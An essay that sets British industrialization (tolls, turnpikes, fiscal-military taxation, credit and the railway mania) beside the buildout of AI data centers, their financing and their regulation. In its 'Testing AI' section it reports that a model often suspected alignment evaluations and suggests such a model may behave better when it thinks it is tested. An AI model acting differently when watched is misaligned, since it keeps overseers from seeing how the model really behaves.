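A parliament of landowners does not guarantee useful reform, either. In *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) find that parliaments representing wealth holders have not always been good for growth. They also reject the idea that secure property or growth suddenly appeared in 1688. Murrell cites similarly mixed findings by Dan Bogart. Investment in roads and rivers rose in the 1690s, apparently because Crown and Parliament fought less, but investment by the East India Company did not rise and may have fallen, because elections made its position less certain.

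### Roads, tolls and a national market

Transport shows most clearly why it matters who holds which rights. Timber merchants on one stretch of the Rhine complained about roughly twenty separate tolls. Each toll collector wanted more money and ignored how a higher toll would reduce traffic for the others.

A textbook model illustrates the damage. Let traffic be 1 − T, where T is the total toll, and suppose that carrying traffic costs the river's owners nothing. A single owner of the whole river earns most with a toll of 1/2, which leaves traffic at 1/2. If n owners each set their own toll, each charges 1/(n + 1). With twenty owners, the total toll rises to 20/21 and traffic falls to 1/21. No owner can fix this alone, even though merchants ship less than a tenth as much as under the single owner and the twenty owners together earn less than a fifth of what that owner would.

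England had the opposite problem. Its rulers forbade local governments to charge tolls, so nobody had a reason to improve the roads. In 1700 traffic averaged 2.3 miles an hour in summer and 1.5 in winter. Turnpike trusts could charge tolls but not make a profit. The landowners and merchants behind them gained because a better road could raise income from nearby property by as much as a fifth per acre. By 1820 speeds had reached eight miles an hour. Carrying a ton of freight one mile by road cost about 1.2 shillings in 1700 and 0.7 in 1800, after adjusting for inflation.

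Water transport was far cheaper, at 0.12 shillings per ton-mile on a good river in 1700. Improvers dredged rivers and nearly doubled their navigable length, to 1,600 miles by 1750. Companies then dug 4,000 miles of canal before 1840. The Bridgewater canals halved the cost of coal in Manchester. By Dimitruk and Southwood's figures, transport costs fell by 75 percent overall.

Mokyr (2024), in *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, also counts the absence of internal tariffs among Britain's main institutional advantages over the continent. The economist Mancur Olson gave a political reason why a large market helps. As Mokyr and Nye (2007) describe his view, the upheavals of the seventeenth century made Britain a single jurisdiction under a strong national government, which weakened the groups that profited from local privileges. A guild that controls one town can keep prices up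 only if goods from the next town stay out.

Cheaper transport let each region specialise in what it did best. Cheshire made cheese, Stoke pottery, Burton beer and Sheffield steel. Wheat prices also converged across the country. A potter who sells only to one village has to make every kind of pot, but a workshop that supplies the whole country can give each worker a single task and buy equipment that would otherwise stand idle.

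This is Smithian growth, and Mokyr argues that on its own it would have "fizzled out." The limits on its gains support his argument. If transport makes up a third of the price of coal, even free transport can lower the price by only a third, and only once. Splitting a job into ten tasks may help a great deal, but further splitting adds less. The Dutch had excellent credit and a largely urban, commercial economy, yet their golden age ended around 1680 and more than a century of relative stagnation followed. This fits Mokyr's argument, though one country can't settle the matter.

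Mokyr calls Britain's political and market institutions necessary but insufficient, and compares them to fertile soil that still needed seeds, in the form of new techniques in power, metals, textiles and chemistry. Good markets may have helped produce some of those techniques, because inventors earn more when they can sell across a whole country. Mokyr criticizes North for assuming that innovation would follow automatically once property was safe and government behaved well.

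### Land and consent for AI's power supply

An AI company that builds a data center in Britain or the United States has little reason to fear that the government will seize it. Getting permission to build is the harder part. A data center needs a site and a great deal of electricity, which may mean new generators and power lines. The company's problem is closer to that of Zenobia Hough, who clearly owned her property but couldn't use it, than to that of the merchants who lost their bullion in the Tower.

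Like a canal, a long power line crosses many people's land and carries nothing until the last stretch is in place. Governments can often force landowners to sell, but the builder may still need approval from several planning bodies and have to defeat court challenges. When each of these bodies and courts can block the project, the odds of completing it resemble those with 20 landowners under the unanimity rule. Data centers are easier to site because a developer can look for a county that wants one or build next to an existing power station, though this flexibility helps only while spare power is available.

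Dimitruk and Southwood see zoning, environmental rules and judicial review as today's version of rigid property rights, and suggest buying out opponents rather than overriding them. Their examples are mostly about housing. Japan, Taiwan and Korea each let large majorities of landowners approve new plans, and rebuilt roughly a third of their cities that way. The approach may be harder to apply to AI, because landowners beside a turnpike used the road and collected higher rents, while a family beside a power line may not benefit from it at all. Developers could offer cheaper electricity or pay more local tax, and they will be able to afford generous offers if AI is very profitable. Someone still needs the authority to accept on behalf of the whole area, or a single holdout can block the deal.

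The number of applications could also become a problem. Suppose an office can review 100 projects a year and receives 100 applications in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. It would end the fourth year with a backlog of 1,100 applications, or eleven years of work, even if each review took no longer than before. Larger projects would mean fewer applications, and AI could speed up the paperwork, but public hearings and lawsuits would still take people's time.

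Parliament faced a milder form of this problem when it handled enclosures one act at a time. It standardized the procedure in 1801 and in 1845 set up a permanent body to deal with the remaining fields, by which time most of the enclosure was done.

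## Taxation, war and state capacity

The British government left canals and turnpikes to private companies and local trusts, and spent most of its own money on war. According to Ogilvie's *State Capacity and Economic Growth* (2022), only about 12 percent of its spending from 1688 to 1815 went to civilian purposes. The rest paid for the army, the navy and the debts of earlier wars. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called this a fiscal-military state, one that organizes its taxes, offices and borrowing around fighting. Britain had such a state when it began to industrialize, and economists still argue over whether the state helped or industry grew in spite of it.

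### How Britain came to tax more than France

Just before 1688, English taxes were 3 or 4 percent of national income, according to O'Brien's *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State* (2008). Even during the Dutch wars of the 1660s and 1670s, they barely exceeded 5 percent. Shortly after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, peacetime revenue was about fifteen times as high, while national output had tripled. If the two figures are comparable, taxes had risen to 15 to 20 percent of income. Much of this calculation comes from O'Brien's *The political economy of British taxation, 1660-1815* (1988).

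In the middle of the seventeenth century, the king of France had about five times the revenue of England's Charles I. By the second half of the eighteenth century, Britain taxed much more heavily than France. British taxes took 16 to 24 percent of the value of goods produced and French taxes took 9 to 13 percent, according to estimates quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011). These percentages overstate the share of all income because they leave out services. China's imperial taxes took about 5 percent of national output.

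Britain overtook France partly by moving tax collection from private businessmen to government officials. European kings commonly leased tax collection to syndicates of businessmen, called tax farmers. The farmers promised the king a fixed sum, lent him money in advance and kept whatever they collected above the fixed sum. They had no reason to pursue revenue that cost more to collect than they could keep. In 1670 the English customs farmers annoyed Charles II by asking what allowance they would get if he went to war with Holland again. He cancelled their lease and put the customs under his own officials. The excise, a tax on goods such as beer and spirits, was brought under royal officials about twelve years later. The Treasury had supervised the farmers closely for years, and it took over many of their staff and methods.

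France used private tax collectors until the Revolution, and many nobles, towns and provinces had exemptions. Only 20 percent of the direct taxes collected for the French crown in 1609 reached Paris. In England, tax laws applied almost uniformly across the country, and officials sent the money to the Exchequer, the central treasury in London.

Parliament still refused to let the state find out what people earned. The Civil War had begun partly as a tax revolt, and for over a century afterward landowners resisted any serious assessment of their incomes. Ministers instead relied on taxes on goods and services, which raised about three quarters of revenue after 1713. Britain had no real income tax until 1799.

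Brewer gave much of the credit to the excise officers who travelled the counties inspecting producers, and thought their office came closer to a modern bureaucracy than any other in eighteenth-century Europe. He also took the excise to be a tax on British goods. But Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, found in the ledgers that excise officers also taxed imports such as tea, tobacco and foreign spirits, while the customs service taxed British coal. When they sorted the revenue by product, traded goods accounted for 54 percent of the growth in customs and excise revenue between 1689 and 1818. This count is deliberately low, since it treats all salt and hides as British. A good deal of Britain's fiscal strength therefore came from ports, above all London, and from products that people kept buying when the price went up.

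### What industry gained from a state built for war

A strong central government could replace many local taxes on trade, like the tolls on the Rhine, with a single one. A model in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) shows how this can raise output by half without making workers any richer. Suppose a worker can produce goods worth 1 at home, 2 for the local district or 3 for a wider market, and that producing for the wider market means doing some of the work in a neighboring district. If a different lord taxes each district, the two taxes together can take everything the worker earns from the market. Everyone then produces locally, and the lords take 1 of the 2 each worker produces. A single ruler sets one tax that leaves market production worthwhile, so output per worker rises to 3. But the ruler takes 2, so the worker still keeps 1.

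The navy protected merchant ships and helped Britain take colonies and trade from its rivals. A 74-gun warship cost £50,000 in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England, but the trade that the navy protected helped pay for the fleet. By 1818, tea, tobacco, coffee, sugar and spices brought in more than half of the revenue from traded goods, and much of that trade depended on British force. War and trade policy were hard to separate. Dal Bó and colleagues found that 79 percent of the tax laws Parliament passed between 1689 and 1714 mentioned war.

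Military orders also gave metalworkers steady business. The historian Priya Satia argues in *Empire of Guns* (2018) that the government's demand for firearms drove the growth of metalworking around Birmingham, where many small workshops made separate parts of each gun. Some military techniques had civilian uses. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson adapted his method of boring cannon to make accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But every major power bought guns, which is a difficulty for Satia's argument. The Prussian state devoted 90 percent of its spending to the military in 1752, yet Prussia industrialized late. Weapons orders probably helped Britain because it already had skilled workshops that could learn from them.

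The state also kept order at home, sometimes against people who had lost their jobs to machines. When textile workers smashed machinery in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. O'Brien thinks that protection from invasion and theft was the main thing an early modern state could offer investors, and that private institutions could handle much of the rest.

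### What it cost

Taxes on beer, salt, soap and candles fell heavily on ordinary households, which spent nearly everything they earned. These taxes left them with less to spend on manufactured goods. War borrowing competed with industry for savings, but some lenders would not have invested in industry anyway, so each pound borrowed probably displaced less than a pound of private investment. By the end of the wars with France, interest on the national debt took about 60 percent of tax revenue.

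O'Brien defends the spending by arguing that Britain's rivals were violent too, so a weaker navy would have meant lost trade and perhaps invasion rather than peace. Ogilvie replies that this makes the state useful mainly as protection against other states, much like a protection racket. She also points out that overseas trade and finance, the sectors war is supposed to have helped, were small parts of the British economy. The wars of 1793 to 1815 killed about five million people in Europe and disrupted trade around the world.

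Both arguments can be right, because they are about different questions. Britain fought mostly on foreign soil and usually won, so the wars may have left it better off than France or the Netherlands. That could help explain why Britain industrialized first, but it is much weaker evidence that Europe needed those wars to industrialize at all.

### Why rulers build states

Tax offices take years to build, and whoever pays for them may not be in power when the money arrives. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson built a model around this problem, in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), and later work. A simplified version has two groups of equal size, one of which runs the government. That group must decide whether to invest in the ability to collect an extra pound per person later. To each of its members, that pound will on average be worth

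V = p·a + (1 − p)[(1 − q)·g + q·h]

Here p is the probability of a common threat, usually war, and a is what a pound per person spent on defense is worth to everybody if the threat occurs. If there is no threat, the government hands the money out. Each member of today's ruling group gets g if the group is still in power and h if it has lost power, which happens with probability q. The extra tax costs each person a pound, so investing makes sense only if V exceeds 1 by enough to cover the cost of the new offices.

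Suppose a is 3, g is 1.6 and h is 0.4. With no threat of war and an even chance of losing power, V is 1, so the group builds nothing. If the chance of war rises to one half, V rises to 2 and investment looks attractive to the group, even though it may soon lose power. With no threat and only a 10 percent chance of losing power, V is 1.48, and the group may build a strong state for a less appealing reason, which is to take money from everyone else.

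Besley and Persson found that countries with more war in their past have greater capacity to tax today. Gennaioli and Voth object that war alone can't explain this, because medieval Europe was full of wars but produced few strong states, and rulers often fought for personal glory, which benefited nobody else. In their model, the effect of war depends on how much money matters to winning. When it matters little, a ruler who builds up his revenue mostly makes himself worth attacking. When it matters a lot, united countries compete to raise taxes, while divided ones, where centralizing is expensive, give up.

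Gennaioli and Voth compared tax revenue with the outcomes of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, the richer side usually won, and with a large enough advantage it was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent. Gennaioli and Voth attribute the change to cannon, expensive new fortresses and standing armies. They also found that after 1650, tax pressure, measured in days of wages per person, fell in a third of the 50-year periods for divided states, compared with an eighth for united ones. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only one twentieth by 1780.

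The pattern fits the model, but the statistical evidence is fragile. The regression for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles, and the later estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The regressions on tax pressure have 53 observations. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not trying to prove causation.

A threat doesn't always produce a response. In the nineteenth century, both Japan and China faced growing pressure from Western powers. Japan rebuilt its state, as Koyama and colleagues (2018) describe, while China attempted more limited reforms.

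### Did stronger states grow faster?

War can explain why states became stronger, but that doesn't establish that their strength made their economies grow. The main statistical case that it did comes from Dincecco and Katz (2012). In *State Capacity and Long-Run Performance*, they compared 11 European countries over four centuries and found large and significant economic gains where states could tax effectively and provide public services. In the later published version, which covers 1650 to 1913, countries with higher revenue per person and centralized tax systems had higher incomes.

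Ogilvie found a serious problem in the income data Dincecco and Katz used. Before 1820, their study had figures only for 1600 and 1700, and it filled the gaps with straight lines. If a country reformed its taxes in 1790, a straight line from 1700 to 1820 cannot show whether growth changed that year or in the next decade. The study also dates centralized taxation to 1066 in England and to after 1790 everywhere else, which exaggerates how different England was. Dincecco and Katz conceded that their estimates are not causal.

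The countries in the middle of the range fit the theory badly. Ogilvie compares revenue per person, measured in days of an unskilled worker's wages, with income per person.

| Country | State capacity | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Highest revenue per person in Europe | Stagnated after 1670 and industrialized late |
| Prussia | Close to the highest after the Netherlands by 1750 | Poor and slow-growing |
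| Spain | A third of state spending on civilian purposes, 1760–1800 | Stagnant until after 1800 |
| China | Officials chosen by examination for centuries | Became poorer from 1690 to 1840 |
| England | High revenue only toward 1800 | Grew steadily from about 1650 |

England's growth began well before its revenue became exceptional by this measure, so some of the causation must run from wealth to taxes. But growth can't explain the whole increase, since British revenue rose five times as much as output. The revenue figures also overstate the gap between rich and poor states, because they leave out local taxes, forced labor and payments in grain, which mattered most in poor countries. One Russian army of 35,000 soldiers used 13,000 serfs for transport and digging, work that doesn't appear as tax revenue.

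How a state used its power also mattered. Capable officials in Germany and Sweden enforced the privileges of guilds, landlords and merchant companies, which kept out competitors and new products. Spain's civilian spending included large subsidies for royal factories that made cloth, china and playing cards but eventually went bankrupt.

In *States and economic growth*, the standard review of this research, Johnson and Koyama (2017) stress how differently countries built their states. Limits on the king helped England, but similar limits hastened the decline of Poland, where reforms failed because the assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously. Johnson and Koyama conclude that the link between state capacity and growth depends on circumstances. They argue that modern growth came from expanding markets and innovation, and that strong states mattered because they permitted this growth and protected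 it from war and from groups seeking special privileges. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that capable states also tend to have other things that help growth. In *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*, Koyama agreed, but replied that all research on the causes of growth has the same problem.

A takeoff seems to need enough government to keep the peace and enforce contracts, but there is little evidence that additional taxing power speeds it up.

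### Governments as customers and protectors of AI

The United States and China already have governments that can keep order and protect a data center, so an AI takeoff in either country wouldn't have to wait for a stronger state in these respects. It doesn't depend much on military orders either. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), so a $200 million contract is less than half a percent of its annual revenue. Defense orders could still steer AI toward particular uses, as the navy's needs did with metalworking.

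States also try to keep the gains from AI at home. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not access through websites and apps. It also exempts technology that is already public. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling AI services to foreigners while the most valuable models stay under Chinese control. Early modern governments similarly tried to manage flows of goods, workers and knowledge at their rivals' expense. Such controls mainly affect who gains, and would slow a takeoff only in countries that can neither build comparable models nor buy access to them.

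### Testing AI

An excise officer could measure a brewer's vats because he knew something about brewing. A government that wants to supervise AI needs people who understand the models, and most of those people work for AI companies. Britain has built some of this expertise in its AI Security Institute, but testing is getting harder. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, much as a brewer who knows when the officer is coming can hide some beer.

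Private evaluators do much of the remaining work, with the companies' permission. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The arrangement resembles tax farming in that the state relies on outsiders for knowledge it lacks. Charles II's Treasury learned from the tax farmers and then hired many of them, and governments could do the same with evaluators if they can match the pay.

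Britain also wants international rules and has said it will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). In Besley and Persson's model, a common threat makes state capacity worth paying for, which gives some reason for hope because an AI accident could hurt the government and its opponents alike. But a government that fears falling behind other countries may not want its own companies to wait for inspectors.

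Developers can build powerful models without government testers, so a takeoff doesn't strictly need them. Testing could still limit the takeoff's speed if the law required approval before release and the testing office had too few staff. Weak testing could also slow growth later if it failed to prevent a serious accident that led governments to shut systems down.

### Taxing an economy with fewer wages

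Modern governments raise much of their revenue by taxing work. In the United States, individual income taxes bring in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. If AI replaces workers, this tax base could shrink, but the effect on revenue depends on how much the economy grows.

Suppose wages make up 60 percent of national income and profits the other 40, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15. On an income of 100, it collects 24. If AI cuts wages to 20 percent of income, the same rates bring in only 18. But if total income also doubles, revenue rises to 36. Explosive growth would therefore tend to solve the revenue problem, at least where the profits arise. Public finances would be in more danger if AI took over many jobs while output grew slowly, and people who had lost their wages needed help.

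Governments would have to tax profits, data centers or purchases more heavily. Data centers are easy to find and their electricity is already metered, but a company can build its next one in another country. Countries without data centers would be worse off, because they could lose taxable wages while the profits went abroad. They could still tax AI services that their residents buy. Britain similarly taxed Chinese tea when it reached London, because it could not tax the growers in China.

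## Credit and investment, from the financial revolution to AI data centres

The Londoners who lent James I money for one year in 1617 waited eleven years to get it back. A century later, people were lending to the British government at lower interest and with no repayment date. The historian P. G. M. Dickson called the changes in government finance after 1688 a financial revolution, and the term is still used.

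### Debt that lenders could sell

Lenders accepted permanent loans because they could sell them. The government promised a fixed payment every year and set aside particular taxes to cover it. If a bond pays C a year forever and investors want a return of r, its price is

P = C / r

A bond that pays £3 a year, with no fixed repayment date, sells for £100 when investors want a 3 percent return and for £60 when they want 5 percent. A holder who needs cash during a war may therefore have to sell at a loss. But the government still pays only £3 a year and never has to repay the £100 at a bad moment. In the 1750s the British government merged many of its loans into one standard bond, the consol, so buyers didn't have to study the terms of each old loan.

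The Bank of England also began as a way for the government to raise money. In 1694 a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent, and in return they could set up a bank. Its shares soon traded in the coffee houses near the Royal Exchange, along with government debt and the shares of the East India Company. The market had its first great crash in 1720, after the South Sea Company offered its own shares in exchange for government debt and the share price rose about sevenfold within months. The crash ruined many people, but afterwards the government's debt was cheaper and easier to trade.

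North and Weingast expected private borrowers to benefit as well, since a market that could price government debt could also price other loans. The early factories don't fit this view well, because they needed little money.

### Cheap factories and scarce loans

A water-powered cotton mill of the type Richard Arkwright built in the 1770s and 1780s cost roughly £3,000 to £5,000, and a small workshop cost far less. Robert Owen, later a famous mill owner, started by making spinning machines in Manchester with £100 borrowed from his brother. A new manufacturer could rent part of a building and buy cotton on credit. He often paid with a bill of exchange, a written promise to pay in, say, three months, which the cotton dealer could use to pay his own suppliers.

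After that, profits could pay for expansion without a bank or stock exchange. If a mill earns 20 percent a year on its capital and the owner reinvests three quarters of that, its capital grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in five years.

Mill owners may have relied on profits partly because loans were hard to get. In *Credit Rationing and Crowding-Out During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historians Temin and Voth studied the records of Hoare's Bank in London from 1702 to 1862 and found considerable evidence that government borrowing crowded out private loans, especially in wartime. Usury laws capped the interest that private lenders could charge, and Hoare's made more than 90 percent of its loans at the cap, so when money was short, the bank lent less. Temin and Voth therefore think the volume of lending is a better measure of crowding out than private interest rates, in which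 earlier researchers had found little sign of war borrowing.

The government could get around the cap on interest by selling its bonds at a discount, an option mill owners did not have. A bond that pays £3 a year yields 6 percent if the buyer gets it for £50.

In 1714 Parliament lowered the cap from 6 percent to 5, which sounds like good news for borrowers. Temin and Voth, in *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment*, found that the average loan and the smallest loan both became much larger, that secured loans became more important again, and that people without good connections found it harder to borrow. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each loan costs the bank F to arrange, the bank pays c for its funds, and it expects to lose a fraction p of what it lends. The smallest loan worth making at interest rate r is

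L = F / (r − c − p)

If F is £5, c is 3 percent and p is 1 percent, the smallest worthwhile loan is £250 under the old 6 percent cap and £500 under the new 5 percent cap. For a riskier borrower, with p at 2 percent, the minimum is £500 under the old cap, and under the new one the bank makes no money on a loan of any size. Temin and Voth conclude in *Private borrowing during the financial revolution* that bank credit in the early eighteenth century was cheap but not widely available.

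This evidence falls well short of showing that industry grew more slowly as a result. Hoare's was one London bank with mostly wealthy customers, and few of the loans it refused would have gone to Lancashire cotton mills. EH.Net's review of *Prometheus Shackled*, Temin and Voth's book on this research, notes that only one chapter directly addresses the claim in the book's title and describes that chapter as speculative.

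### Could the debt have helped?

Voth has also argued, with Ventura, that the borrowing was good for industry. *Debt into Growth* (Ventura and Voth, 2015) starts from the fact that Britain, the country that borrowed most, was the first to industrialize. British public debt passed 200 percent of GDP, according to a column of theirs quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. They agree that outside finance contributed little to the new industries, but argue that the debt helped by changing what landowners did with their money.

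Before there were good bonds to buy, a rich nobleman with spare income might drain another field or improve another farm, even for a low return. Once he could buy government debt instead, he hired fewer laborers. This left more workers for textiles and iron, at lower wages than those industries would otherwise have paid. Suppose a mill has sales of £1,000, would otherwise pay £600 in wages, and has other costs of £300. If wages are 5 percent lower, its profit rises from £100 to £130, and an owner who reinvests all his profit can expand 30 percent faster.

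The argument also explains why many noble families fell behind. They neither lent to nor invested in the new industries, so others earned the high returns.

Some evidence weakens this argument. At least some farm improvements were worth the money, since better farming fed the towns and released workers from the land. And if high wages made labor-saving machines worth buying, holding wages down would have weakened the reason to mechanize. Both effects could have operated at once. Ventura and Voth plausibly explain why heavy borrowing did not prevent industrialization, but it is harder to show that industrialization would have been slower without the borrowing.

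### What local banks added

Finance looks more important in the nineteenth century, when industry was spreading. A 1708 law had limited English banks other than the Bank of England to six partners, so the many banks outside London were small. In *Banking and industrialization*, Heblich and Trew compared 10,528 parishes in England and Wales between 1817 and 1881. Where employment in finance was one standard deviation higher in 1817, industrial employment grew 0.93 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to about 80 percent more industrial jobs by 1881.

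Banks also open where business is already good, which could produce the same pattern. Heblich and Trew tried to remove this effect with an instrument, a factor that influenced where banks were but, they argue, had no other connection with later industrial growth. If their causal interpretation is right, access to a bank substantially influenced where industry spread after 1817. But their data begin decades after the first cotton mills, so the study can't show that banks started the process. Alexander Gerschenkron argued that banks played a larger role in countries that industrialized later, such as Germany.

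### Railways could not start small

A mill owner could begin with a few machines and add more each year, but a company building a railway between two cities had to buy land, build bridges and lay track before it sold many tickets. It therefore needed money from thousands of strangers. Parliament granted each company limited liability, which made it easier to attract these investors.

Investors had reason to be hopeful, because a railway mania in the 1830s had made money for investors despite being wildly speculative (Odlyzko 2010, *This time is different*). A much larger one followed in the 1840s. According to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, railway shares roughly doubled in a few years, and in 1845 the government authorized around 3,000 miles of track, about as much as in the previous fifteen years combined. Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters bought shares. At its peak, railway construction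 took 7 percent of GDP and half of all investment in the country. Odlyzko puts the capital investment in the manias of the 1840s and 1860s at 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP. Over the roughly five years of the 1840s mania, that averages 3 to 4 percent a year.

The way companies sold shares made the losses worse. An investor might put down £5 for a £50 share and owe the other £45, which the company called for as it built the line. If the expected value of the line then fell by 10 percent, the fully paid share would be worth £45, and the investor would have lost his whole deposit and still owe the rest. Share prices began to fall late in 1845, but construction did not peak until 1847, so people spent years paying for railways they already knew were disappointing. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their peak value.

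*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) rejects the popular explanation that the mania drew in naive amateurs. Experience evidently did not keep investors from making the same mistake as most of the market.

Britain's railway network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850. But the companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorized during the boom, and for years afterward investors avoided ordinary railway shares. They would buy bonds or preference shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do. This only partly solved the problem, because the law generally limited a railway's loans to about a quarter of its capital. Towns wanted more lines and engineers knew how to build them, so a shortage of finance was holding construction back.

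### Who is paying for AI

AI companies face a financing problem much closer to the railways' than to Robert Owen's. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion. He expects US companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. In his comparison, that is a larger share of GDP than the United States spent on its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. It is about the same annual share as Britain spent during its railway mania, but would last eight years instead of five.

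*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts spending in 2026 at about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or $840 billion a year, which is still below that level.

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for their data centers out of what they earned. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly capital spending of five of them (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) more than quadrupled, from about $97 billion to over $400 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it is more than the cash their businesses bring in. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *When Tech Giants Become "Shadow Banks"* (2026) that Amazon's spending exceeded its cash from operations by $42.4 billion in the year to September. It also cites an estimate by the rating agency S&P that the five companies and SpaceX had raised over $400 billion in debt and shares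 by the end of August.

Much of the rest is borrowing. By late November, one estimate of AI-related debt issued in 2026 stood at $599 billion and a Federal Reserve measure at more than $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). A growing share of the debt is owed by separate companies, each set up to own one project. Such a company borrows to build a data center and leases it to a tenant such as Meta, whose rent the lenders rely on. This brings in investors who would never lend to an AI startup, but small errors can be costly. If the owner of a campus puts up 20 percent of the price and borrows the rest, a 20 percent fall in the campus's value wipes out the owner's stake, much as a 10 percent fall wiped out a railway investor's deposit.

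The companies that develop the most advanced models depend even more on other people's money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

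Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss, which also counts items outside ordinary operations, was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026)). The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about two gigawatts, and completing all 183 would take about ninety more offerings of the same size.

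### Is credit already the limit?

Brill (2026) writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. He manages bond investments at Invesco, so he sees the market as a lender. For most of 2026, lenders seemed willing to lend. Yicai reports that the extra interest big cloud companies pay over government debt rose between September 2025 and July 2026, but it stayed low for the technology sector as a whole. S&P expected worldwide bond sales by non-financial companies to grow by 14 percent in 2026, and by about 7 percent excluding technology companies, so other borrowers had not lost access to the bond market.

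There are some signs of strain. On October 30, S&P lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative because of uncertainty about its capital spending and cash flow. Bond yields around the world had also climbed to their highest level in decades, and Moody's chief economist, Mark Zandi, warned that if interest rates stayed that high for more than a quarter or two, AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble. The companies also depend on each other financially. Microsoft, for example, owns 27 percent of OpenAI and is its largest supplier of computing, so a bad year for OpenAI would hurt Microsoft as both an investor and a supplier.

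AI investment may already be crowding out other kinds of investment. Furman finds that US private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The AI boom may have contributed to this decline through higher interest rates, as the Federal Reserve tries to keep the boom from adding to inflation. The pattern resembles the crowding out that Temin and Voth found in wartime London, but Furman's comparison does not establish that AI caused the whole decline.

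Data center spending has so far raised American GDP by a surprisingly small 0.3 percent, according to Furman's calculation using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that 75 percent of the extra went to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent for American producers. Including the effect of rising share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent. The calculation excludes any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small.

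If investors lost confidence, the damage to AI might last longer than the damage the railway crash caused. Track and bridges from the 1840s carried trains for decades, even where investors had lost money on them. About two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which newer chips may make obsolete within a few years. The buildings and power connections would survive, and a later owner could buy them cheaply but would need to install new computing equipment.

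### How much investment explosive growth would need

Even perfectly willing lenders can't finance more than an economy is able to produce. Let v be the value of the capital stock (machines, buildings and so on) divided by a year's output. If this ratio stays constant, capital has to grow as fast as output, at a rate g. The economy must also replace the fraction d of its capital that wears out each year. The share of output that has to go into investment is therefore

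I / Y = v(g + d)

An ordinary rich country might have a capital-to-output ratio of 3, growth of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. It would have to invest 21 percent of its output, which is realistic. At 30 percent growth, it would have to invest 3 × 35 = 105 percent, which is impossible even if it consumed nothing. The table gives the share for other cases, all with depreciation at 5 percent.

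| Capital per unit of yearly output | 3% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 45% | 105% |
| 2 | 16% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

A country can exceed the limit for a while by importing machines and paying for them later, as the United States now does with chips, but the world as a whole can't because it has no one to borrow from.

A ratio of 1 makes 30 percent growth possible, though still demanding. Suppose a country produces 100, invests 20 and has 80 left for everything else. If it raises investment to 35, it has only 65 left that year. But if output then grows to 130, it can invest 35 percent of that and have 84.5 left, more than the original 80. The first year is the hardest, because people have to give up almost a fifth of what they normally use. Foreign lenders could help cover that shortfall.

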